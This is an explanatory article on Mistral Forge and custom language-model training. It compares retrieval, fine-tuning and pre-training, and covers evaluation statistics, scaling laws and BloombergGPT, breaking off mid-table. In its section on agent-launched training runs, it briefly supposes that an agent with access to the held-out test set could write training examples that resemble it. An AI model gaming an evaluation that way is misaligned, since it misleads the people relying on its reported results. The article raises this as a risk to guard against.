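# Mistral Forge: training a company's own AI model compared with fine-tuning and retrieval

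## What is Mistral Forge, and what are the alternatives to it?

Mistral Forge is a platform that companies and governments use to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on their own data. The French company Mistral AI launched it on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference in San Jose, California. Forge covers the work from preparing the data to running the finished model, and for a fee Mistral's researchers join the customer's team.

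Mistral is a young company that sells mostly to other organizations. In September 2026, Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion investment that nearly doubled Mistral's valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral reported more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, in its announcement of the round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

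VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* and Mistral AI's product page for Forge list six organizations as early partners. ASML, which led Mistral's previous funding round, makes the machines that print computer chips. Ericsson builds telephone networks, and Reply is an IT consultancy. The other three are the European Space Agency (ESA) and two public bodies from Singapore: DSO National Laboratories, which does defence research, and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other public safety services.

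In Techstrong.ai's conference report *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*, Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, said the intended buyers are governments that want a model attuned to their own culture, financial firms under strict compliance rules, and manufacturers with very technical needs. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* (2026) judged that Forge suits organizations with the budget, data and technical staff for custom training, and cited analysts who expected few to adopt it soon.

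### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Mistral Small 4, which Mistral released in the same week as Forge, has 119 billion weights. Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 750 words is roughly 1,000 tokens.

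Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and computes, at each point, a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. For example, in the sentence "The pump lost pressure because the seal had failed", a model might give "failed" a probability of 5% after "had". The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7. Pre-training aims to reduce the average error over the whole text, and a model that gets good at this also learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

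A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions well. Later stages, together called post-training, shape its behaviour. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

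The ways a customer can train a model depend on who holds its weights. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The customer can train such a model only in the ways the owner offers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, although the developer may keep the training data secret. Mistral has released open-weight models since its founding. One of the largest is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Mistral published its weights in October 2026, as it announced in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*.

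### Four ways to fit a model to one company

A company that makes industrial pumps might have thirty years of manuals, design notes and repair reports, and its own fault codes. A technician asks a general model what to do about code 47 on a Series 9 pump. The model wasn't trained on the documents that explain the code, because they have never left the company. It will reply that it doesn't have the information or, worse, give a guess.

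The company has four ways to close the gap.

| Route | Do the weights change? | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | No | A searchable store of company documents | The same model, answering with the relevant passages in front of it |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, either all of them or a small added set | Example questions with the desired answers | A version of the model that handles such tasks in the desired way |
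| Continued pre-training | Yes | Large amounts of plain company text | A model familiar with the company's language and subject matter |
| Training from scratch | Yes, starting from random values | A vast body of general text, plus the company's own | A new model that inherits no weights from an earlier one |

With RAG, software splits the manuals and reports into passages and indexes them. When the technician asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer from the page on code 47 and can point the technician to that page. If the engineers change the repair procedure, the company replaces the document, and the next answer follows the new version. RAG doesn't train the model on pumps, though, so if the search misses the right page, the model guesses as it would without RAG.

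Supervised fine-tuning, the most common form of fine-tuning, trains a model on example questions and answers. The pump maker might collect 2,000 real questions from technicians, each with an answer that its best engineers have approved. Training makes the model more likely to answer in the same way, with the right format, safety checks before repairs and the company's own names for parts. A cheaper variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones. Many providers sell fine-tuning through an API, so the customer uploads a file of examples and gets access to its own version of the model. That version will probably handle questions about code 47 well if the examples cover it, but 2,000 examples contain only a small part of the information in thirty years of reports.

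Continued pre-training uses the company's whole archive. Nobody has to write questions and answers, because the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now on the company's documents. Code 47 may appear in hundreds of repair reports, often near mentions of worn seals and hot water, and the weights shift to reflect such patterns. Ideally, the model can then discuss the fault without looking anything up, and perhaps connect it with seal wear in a situation that no single document describes. But training on new material can damage older abilities, and the model usually needs another round of post-training before it answers questions properly.

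Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and other professional information, trains its own models. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes its approach, drawing on a conversation with the firm's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The firm first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, but the models got worse at other things as they improved at the target tasks. It now starts from a strong open-weight model, continues pre-training on its own data and then adds several stages of post-training.

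Training from scratch begins with random weights, so the model's first output is gibberish. It has to learn everything, including spelling, from the training text. The pump maker's archive is much too small to teach a model English, so the company would also need a huge stock of general text. In return, the company chooses all of the training text, the languages the model covers and the model's size. The new model has no obvious advantage on code 47 over one that went through continued pre-training, since both were trained on the same repair reports.

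Companies often combine these routes. The pump maker could continue pre-training an open-weight model, fine-tune the result on its engineers' answers, and use retrieval for procedures that change every month. Mistral AI supports these combinations. It offers RAG tools alongside its models, and in *Services* it proposes "training where it matters" together with software agents that draw on the customer's data.

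### Two meanings of "from scratch"

Much of the press presented Forge as a tool for the fourth route. Dataconomy's *Mistral launches Forge for custom enterprise AI models* (2026) said that clients could train models from scratch "rather than simply fine-tuning existing systems". Techstrong.ai's *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* also used the phrase "trained from scratch", but a few paragraphs later it said that the platform draws on Mistral's library of open-weight models, including Mistral Small 4. A company that starts from Mistral Small 4 is not training from scratch, because Mistral has already trained the model's 119 billion weights.

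The confusion arises because "training from scratch" has two meanings. In the strict sense, which researchers usually use, the model's weights start out random. In the looser sense, the company's data enters during pre-training, as plain text in bulk, and not only as fine-tuning examples or retrieved passages. A pump maker that pre-trains Mistral Small 4 further on its archive has trained from scratch only in the loose sense; the strict term for this is continued pre-training. The company avoids the expense of teaching a model English, but it also inherits whatever gaps and biases Mistral's training left.

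Mistral AI describes its offering more broadly and carefully than the headlines do. In *Custom model training*, it offers "Customization from fine tuning to full pre-training". Most of the methods it lists there, including LoRA, extend an existing model, but it also offers to help customers design and train new foundation models, which are general models that others can build on. The Forge product page lists pre-training but never uses the phrase "from scratch", and it recommends LoRA as a way to specialize models "without heavyweight retraining". Mistral AI's current home page invites customers to start with its open-weight models and customize them with Forge.

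Other details also suggest this. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that Forge worked with Mistral's own models at launch and that support for other open-source models would come later. She said Mistral had customized Codestral, its existing model for writing code, for Ericsson. HTX's case is less clear. According to Mistral AI, the agency is fine-tuning existing models and also building its own series, called Phoenix, "pre-trained" on material about Singapore and its public safety services and on ten languages spoken there. That description fits training from random starting weights and continued pre-training of an existing model equally well.

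So Forge does appear to include training from scratch in the strict sense. eWeek summarized the top of Mistral's range as "full pre-training" with a data mixture the customer chooses, which is a natural description of training from scratch. But buying Forge doesn't necessarily include that, and the typical project probably starts from a Mistral model.

### Mistral's case for a model of one's own

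Mistral argues that general models learn mostly from public text, so they miss much of what makes a company good at its work, which is in private documents, code and habits. Salamanca gave VentureBeat the example of a public institution for which Mistral trained a model that could fill in missing passages in damaged ancient manuscripts. Existing models could not do this, she said, "because they've never seen the data".

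Salamanca also said that supervised fine-tuning through an API, which Mistral itself had sold, "gets you to a proof-of-concept state", meaning a trial that shows an idea can work before anyone relies on it. Customers have to go further to reach the performance they want. She added that AI scientists no longer work with such APIs, and that Forge gives customers the methods Mistral uses to train its own flagship models, including its recipes for mixing data and generating more of it.

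Competition is another reason to train a model. Salamanca granted that existing models "can get you very far", but every rival can buy them too, so she thinks a company that wants to stand out has to put its private information into a model of its own.

*How customised AI is delivering real-world impact*, a Business Reporter article that Mistral sponsored, makes the boldest version of these claims. It promises that a model will absorb a company's vocabulary and ways of reasoning as part of how it processes information, "not as a reference layer it can search". It also promises that the benefit will grow over time, because every support ticket the company resolves becomes new training data. The article names no customer and gives no test results to support these promises, so it is useful mainly as a statement of what Mistral wants buyers to believe.

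Instead of training a custom model, a company could use an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks in several steps and uses software tools along the way. The company could connect the best general model to its internal systems through an MCP server, a standard kind of connector. Salamanca said some of her customers have problems that "no MCP server would ever solve". She argued that even firms that rely entirely on agents need reinforcement learning to teach the model how to reason about their particular work. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, made a different case for custom models in *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*. He said a small model cannot match a large one on every topic, but customization lets its owner choose "what we emphasize and what we drop". The pump maker, for example, could have a compact model that is excellent on fault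 codes and poor on subjects unrelated to its business.

The step from private data to a private model is the one most open to dispute. Rivals cannot read the pump maker's repair reports whether the reports are stored in a search index or used to train a model. Exclusive data is therefore as good a reason for retrieval as for training. To argue for training over retrieval, Mistral needs the stronger premise that a model trained on the reports can do things that a general model cannot do with the same reports in its input.

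## What does Forge do at each step from company data to a running model?

Mistral's product page, *Forge*, lists six stages: data preparation, model training, alignment, evaluation, lifecycle management and inference (running the finished model). It describes each in only a few lines. The table below applies the stages to the pump maker, assuming the company starts from an existing Mistral model.

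| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What the pump maker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Manuals, design notes, repair reports | Clean training text and generated examples | The documents, and engineers who can spot errors in them |
| Model training | The prepared text and a base model | A model familiar with pumps | Decisions on model size and computing budget |
| Alignment | That model, with example answers and ratings | A model that answers the way the company wants | Approved answers, and people to rate new ones |
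| Evaluation | The model and a set of test questions | Scores and a list of failures | The questions, the correct answers and a pass mark |
| Lifecycle management | Every model, dataset and setting | A record of versions | Someone who decides which version goes live |
| Inference | The approved model and technicians' questions | Answers | Machines or a hosting contract, and rules on what the model may say |

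A team usually goes round several times, because a poor score in evaluation often sends it back to the data.

### Data preparation

Forge's data pipelines cover acquiring data, curating it and generating more, according to VentureBeat.

For the pump maker, acquiring data means extracting text from file shares, databases and scanned paper manuals. Scans need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into text. Mistral sells an OCR service whose latest version attaches a confidence score to each block of text, so a person can check the doubtful ones. If the OCR software reads "code 47" as "code 41", the model learns the wrong fault.

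Cleaning removes page headers, empty forms, garbled text and anything the model should not learn, such as passwords and customers' names. Readable but outdated text is harder to handle. If the company changed the tightening torque for a bolt in 2015, its archive contains both figures, and next-token training makes the model more likely to produce either one. Software cannot tell which is right unless the documents carry dates or labels, so engineers have to mark what is obsolete.

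The archive may also hold forty copies of one manual. The model would then train on that manual forty times as often as on a manual with a single copy, and would tend to memorize it. A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file, then delete the repeats. A common method for finding near-copies compares short runs of words. If two editions of a manual each contain 10,000 distinct five-word sequences and share 9,500, they contain 10,500 in total, so the overlap is 9,500 / 10,500, or about 90%. The team might keep only the newer edition of any pair above 80%. Duplicates can also distort test scores. If a test question comes from a repair report and a copy of that report stays in the training text, the score partly measures memorization.

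Mistral describes three uses for synthetic data: everyday examples in the customer's terms, rare cases that matter in practice, and cases that involve the customer's policies. Suppose code 47 appears in 600 repair reports, while code 93, a leak of flammable fluid, appears in three. The team can give a language model those three reports and the relevant manual pages, and ask for 200 varied questions and answers about code 93. For policy, the team can generate questions that a technician might ask about bypassing a safety lockout, each answered with a refusal and the approved procedure.

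Generated examples give the model more training data, but they contain no new facts about pumps. If the three reports list the wrong cause for the leak, the 200 examples generated from them will teach the model the same mistake. The engineers therefore need to check at least a sample of the examples before training.

Many companies would struggle at this first stage. In a survey by the research firm Futurum in the first half of 2026, 42% of people who make decisions about their organizations' data said they spend more than half their time maintaining and organizing it. Futurum's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* concluded that most companies do not yet have the clean, well-governed data that custom training needs. It described ASML, ESA and Ericsson as exceptions.

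### Model training and alignment

In the second stage, the model trains on the company's text in bulk. Forge supports dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of them. Mistral Small 4, an MoE model, uses 6 billion of its 119 billion weights for each token. It therefore needs much less computation to run than a dense model of the same size, although the machine still has to hold all 119 billion weights in memory. During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so the team can compare them or restart from an earlier one.

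Forge also adapts models that do not process language. In *Introducing Timestral* (2026), Mistral presented a family of small models that forecast series of numbers, such as readings from a pump's sensors, and offered to adapt them to a customer's data through Forge. In December 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Crash Dynamics, which predicts how a car deforms in a frontal crash. Carmakers will be able to fine-tune it through Forge after Mistral releases the weights in January 2027.

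Alignment, the third stage, fits the model's behaviour to the customer's standards. Forge offers supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning guided by people's ratings. It also offers distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, often to make a smaller, cheaper one. Expert time is the scarce resource at this stage, because only the pump maker's own engineers can judge which of two repair instructions is safer.

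### Evaluation

Mistral proposes measuring a model against "enterprise outcomes" instead of general benchmarks. The pump maker might care most about how many repairs succeed on the first visit. But that figure takes months to collect and depends on spare parts and the technicians' skill. To make quick decisions during training, the company needs a fixed set of test questions.

Suppose its engineers write 300 questions with correct answers, and keep both the questions and the reports they are based on out of the training data. They mark each of the model's answers right or wrong without knowing whether it came from before or after training. The model gets 180 right (60%) before training and 190 (63.3%) after.

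The gain could easily be luck. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A fair test counts only the questions whose result changed. Suppose 30 went from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. If training had made no real difference, each of these 50 questions would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

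By the usual standard, a result counts if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With 50 changed questions, the smallest split that passes is 33 to 17, which chance would match or exceed about 3% of the time. The model would then have 196 right answers, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The more answers training changes, the larger the gain has to be:

| Questions whose result changed, out of 300 | Smallest convincing split | Net gain needed |
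|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 better, 5 worse | 10 questions (3.3 points) |
| 50 | 33 better, 17 worse | 16 questions (5.3 points) |
| 100 | 61 better, 39 worse | 22 questions (7.3 points) |

If the company used a different set of 300 questions for each model, it would need a gain of about 8 points. If both models answered the same 1,200 questions, and one in six results still changed, a gain of 2.5 points would be enough. The company can also ask each question several times and average the results. According to Mistral's developer documentation, its developer platform, Studio, has an evaluation tool that does this and lets users set pass marks. Mistral has not said publicly whether Forge uses the same tool.

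A regression suite is a second set of tests, for things the model could already do. Training on repair reports might make it worse at French, arithmetic or warning about hot surfaces. The suite runs again whenever the data, the prompts or the model version changes, and flags any drop. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out dangerous errors. If the model refuses to bypass the safety lockout in all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean real failures with thousands of technicians asking.

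Drift detection starts once the model is in use. The model's weights stay the same, so its answers can become outdated. The company launches a Series 10 pump, technicians ask about parts that did not exist when training ended, and a new safety rule makes an old answer wrong. The 300 original questions would not reveal these problems, because they and their answers predate the changes. The company has to keep sampling recent questions and scoring the model's answers. Studio can use language models to do the scoring, which is cheap, but those models may also lack information about the new rule. On its custom training page, Mistral offers drift alerts and retraining with human feedback.

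### Versions, audit trail and rollback

According to Mistral, Forge keeps versions of models, datasets, training runs and settings. If version 7 of the pump model gives a technician the wrong torque, the company can look up which training run produced that version, which dataset the run used and what had changed since version 6. It might find, for example, that someone had added a folder of manuals from 2009 to the dataset.

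Mistral also promises that customers can "reproduce decisions and outputs". To do that, the company must have kept the model's weights, the technician's exact question, any documents that a search added to it, and the settings that control random choice. The team can use the record to confirm that the 2009 manuals were in the dataset, but not to prove that they caused the error, because every document in a training run adjusts the same weights. To test whether they did, the team would have to train the model again without them.

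Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. It is quick because the old weights are still in storage, but it undoes whatever version 7 did better. Deleting the 2009 manuals from the dataset doesn't remove their effect from version 7, so the company needs to train a version 8 on the corrected data.

Control over versions is one of Mistral's arguments against renting a model. Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies whose products broke when the provider of a closed model released a new version that gave longer answers. A company that holds its model's weights decides when to change them, but it can get this control by downloading any open-weight model, even if it never trains it. Mistral also retires old models from its API, so its API customers face the same risk as those of other providers.

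### Inference, and where the work runs

The last stage puts the approved model on machines that can run it quickly and cheaply. A common technique, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. At 16 bits per weight, the 119 billion weights of Mistral Small 4 take up about 238 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up about 60 gigabytes, so the model fits on far fewer chips. Mistral lists quantization among its methods for custom models. The rounding can reduce accuracy somewhat, so the company should test the compressed version, which technicians will use.

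Forge can also enforce rules while the model is running. The product page gives no details, but such controls typically check a question or an answer and block it if it breaks a rule. This gives the pump maker a second defence if training has not fully taught the model to refuse lockout questions. The rules are also easier to change than the model's trained behaviour, since they need no new training run.

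Salamanca said training can run on Mistral's own clusters, on Mistral Compute (the company's dedicated infrastructure service) or in the customer's own data centre. The finished model can run on Mistral Compute, in a private cloud or on the customer's premises, and Mistral AI also offers to install its software on equipment at a factory or other site. A company could therefore rent machines for a few weeks of training, then run the model on a few of its own machines.

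Mistral is adding data-centre capacity for such work and aims to have 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027. It is forming a coalition of companies that commit to using its future data centres for several years, as Kitson reported in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026). Members, including Forge's early partner ASML, can use their share of the capacity to train, adapt or run models.

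### Training runs launched by AI agents

Before training, someone must choose many settings, called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The model loses old abilities if the rate is too high and learns little if it is too low. Teams usually find good values by trying many short runs.

According to VentureBeat, AI agents, including Mistral's coding agent Vibe, can use Forge's interfaces to launch training experiments, search for the best hyperparameters, schedule jobs and generate synthetic data. In March 2026 Salamanca said Mistral was "already testing" agents that launch experiments. An engineer at the pump maker might ask Vibe to try five learning rates with each of four mixtures of company and general text. Vibe would start 20 short runs and report which scored best.

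That saves the engineer time, but it makes lucky results more common. In the example with 50 changed questions, a run that makes no real difference has a 1.6% chance of reaching 33 to 17 in the right direction. If the agent tries 20 such runs with independent results, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 28%. With 100 runs, it is about 81%. The company can guard against this by testing the winning run on a second set of questions that it uses for nothing else. The agent should not have access to that set, especially if it also generates training data, because it could write examples that closely resemble the test.

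### What is not public

Mistral has published little about how Forge works. In late November 2026, its developer documentation index listed hundreds of pages, including guides to Vibe and Studio, but none on Forge. It still listed the old fine-tuning API, marked as deprecated and no longer actively supported. The Forge product page gives no training recipes, dataset sizes or test scores, and its only button for prospective customers is "Talk to an expert". Outsiders therefore cannot check Salamanca's claim that Mistral's recipes work better than the free tools and tutorials available elsewhere.

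Mistral Large 4 is the closest thing to a public benchmark for Forge. When Mistral introduced the model in October 2026, it said it had used the same environment for training, customization and reinforcement learning that customers get through Forge. Large 4 scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and Mistral ranked it among the strongest open-weight models. So Mistral's own researchers can produce a strong model with these tools and 3,800 of Nvidia's AI chips. The result is much weaker evidence of what a pump maker would gain from a smaller project on its own archive.

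It is also unclear whether Forge can now train other developers' models, as Mistral promised in March. Neither the documentation index nor the Forge page lists any that it can train. Since August, Mistral has been adding other companies' open models to its API, and the documentation now lists three GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai and one from DeepSeek. But hosting a model only requires running it, while training it also requires recipes that suit its design.

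## What does it take to train a model from scratch on company data?

Mistral keeps its training recipes private, but the basic procedure is much the same everywhere. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, followed that procedure to train a model with 50 billion weights from random starting values. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the data, settings and problems in detail.

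### From random weights to a trained model

The team first builds a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It gives common strings their own tokens and splits rarer ones into pieces. A general tokenizer might cut the name of a pump part into five tokens, while one built on the pump maker's documents might use only one, so the model needs less computation per page. Bloomberg's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, some spanning several words. The tokenizer of BLOOM, an open model of the time, needed about 10% more tokens for the same financial text.

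Next, the team chooses an architecture, meaning the number of weights and how they are arranged. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers that combine it with information from the tokens before it. BloombergGPT has 70 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,680 numbers, called its width. A common estimate for the number of weights is 12 × layers × width², which gives 49.5 billion for BloombergGPT. The table with an entry for each token in the vocabulary adds another billion.

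Training then lowers the average error, or loss, over the text:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave to xₜ, the token at position t. The sum runs over all T positions. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. BloombergGPT has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so each gets a probability of roughly 1/131,072, and the loss starts near ln 131,072, or about 11.8.

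The formula also explains why the model has to learn language before it learns anything about the company. Suppose the fault code "47" makes up one in every 100,000 tokens of the pump maker's archive. Predicting it perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 0.0001. Learning how often each ordinary word occurs lowers it by several points, and learning spelling and grammar brings further large gains. Early in training, the model therefore learns almost entirely general patterns. It also needs those patterns to learn facts. A model learns little about seals from the sentence "The pump lost pressure because the seal had failed" until it has learned how "because" connects two events.

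Training also requires choosing a data mixture, the share of training text that comes from each source, and a learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each step changes the model. Large changes early on can make training unstable, so Bloomberg raised the learning rate gradually to 0.00006 over the first 1,800 steps. It then lowered the rate along a smooth curve so that later steps would refine the model without undoing what it had learned. Each step used 2.1 million tokens at first and 4.2 million after step 7,200.

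The team saved checkpoints and measured the loss on held-out text every 300 steps. After step 115,500, that loss stopped falling. The team cut the learning rate three times and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training to discourage memorization. It ended training at step 146,000 and kept the checkpoint from step 139,200. By that checkpoint, the model had been trained on 569 billion tokens over about 53 days, using 512 Nvidia A100 chips.

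Hardware failures often force a large training run to restart from a checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* describes how Domyn, an Italian company that supplies AI to banks and public bodies, trained a model with 355 billion weights on about 3,000 chips. Loading one checkpoint could take 15 to 20 minutes, and a brief network outage could stop the job.

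### How much text and computing a model needs

The best-known rule for matching a model's size to its data comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Arthur Mensch, now Mistral's chief executive, was one of the four lead authors. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, to find out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. This formula fitted the results:

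L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each weight requires two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. With a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model therefore halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, which makes the best ratio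 of tokens to weights, D/N, about (B/A)^(1/α) at any budget. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20.

Hoffmann's team tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computing as training Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many weights but far less training text. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

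A large company with 10 million documents of 500 words each would have 5 billion words, or about 6.7 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 330 million weights, around 1/360 the size of Mistral Small 4.

Developers of small models now go far beyond the ratio of 20, which minimizes loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may train it for much longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1,900 for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 base models. Among dense models with 1 to 10 billion weights, the median was 1,040 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the company's archive would suit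 a model with only about 6 million weights.

The table shows how much text and computing three training runs would need. The figures are based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100.

| Dense model | Training tokens | Equivalent in 500-word documents | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 million weights | 6.7 billion | 10 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 |
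| 7 billion weights | 140 billion | 210 million | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 |
| 7 billion weights | 15 trillion | 22.5 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 440,000 |

Reaching 40% takes skill. Domyn started at 25% and reached 40% only after changing how it split the model across its chips. At 25%, every run in the table would take 60% longer.

A company that rents 512 chips could finish the 4,100 GPU-hour run in eight hours and even the longest run in about 36 days. Finding enough text is much harder. The middle run needs 21 times as many tokens as the archive of 10 million documents contains, and the longest needs about 2,250 times as many. Most companies would therefore run short of data long before they ran short of computing power, so a useful model trained from scratch has to learn mostly from public or synthetic text.

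### Using the same text many times

One way to get more training tokens is to reuse the same documents. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how much extra epochs help. One model with 8.7 billion weights was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained on 178 billion tokens without repetition.

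Later epochs add less and less. The researchers described the decline with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. For the company's 6.7 billion tokens, four epochs are worth about 25 billion fresh tokens and 16 epochs about 70 billion. More epochs can never raise the total above 107 billion, which is less than the 140 billion tokens that the rule of thumb recommends for a 7-billion-weight model.

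That is still too hopeful, because the formula leaves out the harm that extra epochs can do. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four to five epochs when total training was 20 tokens per weight or less, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight. With a billion unique tokens, their predicted best run had 297 million weights and 5.6 epochs. Using more compute than that made the model worse.

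Better training methods can postpone the damage. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The team then increased weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited computing, the two methods together would match a standard recipe given 5.17 times as much data. A single model with 300 million weights, trained to imitate eight others, kept 83% of the gain from averaging.

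Other gains are smaller or depend on having more text to begin with. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly hid parts of the input during training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Huang and colleagues fed the model's final internal state for each token into its processing of the next. This cut the unique text that a 271-million-weight model needed by up to 41%, but the reduction disappeared when text was very scarce for the model's size. Even if Kim's fivefold gain held for the company's whole archive, 6.7 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 34 billion, a quarter of what the 7-billion-weight model needs under the rule of thumb.

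### Mixing company text with general text

A company can usefully reuse scarce text more times in training if it mixes in plenty of other text. For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training experiments at Apple, mixing a limited supply of German, mathematics or other specialist text with abundant general text. The best results often came from using the scarce text 15 to 20 times, because the constant supply of new general text kept the model from simply memorizing it.

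The number of repetitions is r = h × D_total / D_target, where h is the specialist share of the mixture, D_total is the length of the run in tokens and D_target is the number of unique specialist tokens. If the company used its archive 20 times in the run of 15 trillion tokens, the archive would supply 133 billion tokens, or 0.9%, and the rest would come from elsewhere. This is only a rough guide, since Sedova's models had at most 805 million weights, and the best number of repetitions fell as models grew and rose as runs got longer.

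The same experiments favour using a broader selection of text before repeating any. The team ranked web pages by quality and compared narrow selections with broader ones. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with only the top 1% of pages as the specialist text and 2.33 with the next 9% included. The pump maker would probably do better to add its engineers' ordinary emails and meeting notes than to train on its best manuals for the thirtieth time.

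General text can help even if it doesn't resemble the company's own. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to English text could double the effective amount of training data, even for tasks that don't involve code. Synthetic text can also make up for some of the missing data, but if another company's model writes it, the new model will pick up some of that model's errors and habits.

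*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the case for putting company text into pre-training. The researchers work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation for model training. They trained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text, while others also trained on 300 million tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs, repeated to make up 0.1% to 5% of the mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist text.

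The models trained on the specialist text early finished with a loss 0.8% to 2.0% lower on that text, and they forgot less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. On proofs, the billion-weight model beat a model three times its size that had been trained on them only during fine-tuning. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, it closed only 23% of the gap to the larger model. With 30 million specialist tokens or fewer, the benefit of early training shrank in longer runs, and early training could make the results worse.

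But every model in this comparison started from random weights and was trained on at most 200 billion general tokens. A company could instead start from an open-weight model already trained on trillions. The experiment is good evidence that anyone paying for pre-training should include specialist text from early on, but much weaker evidence that a company should pay for pre-training at all.

Baek and colleagues estimated that training the smaller specialist model would cost less overall than fine-tuning the larger one once the model had processed about a trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per question, a company whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day would take 137 years to process that many, while a public service with a million questions a day would take about 16 months.

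### What happened to BloombergGPT

Bloomberg was about as well placed as any company to train its own model. Its analysts had collected financial documents for four decades, and it assembled 363 billion tokens of them, more than 50 times as much as the company with 10 million documents. Yet most of this was not Bloomberg's own writing:

| Source | Tokens | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial web pages | 298 billion | 42.0% |
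| News from other publishers | 38 billion | 5.3% |
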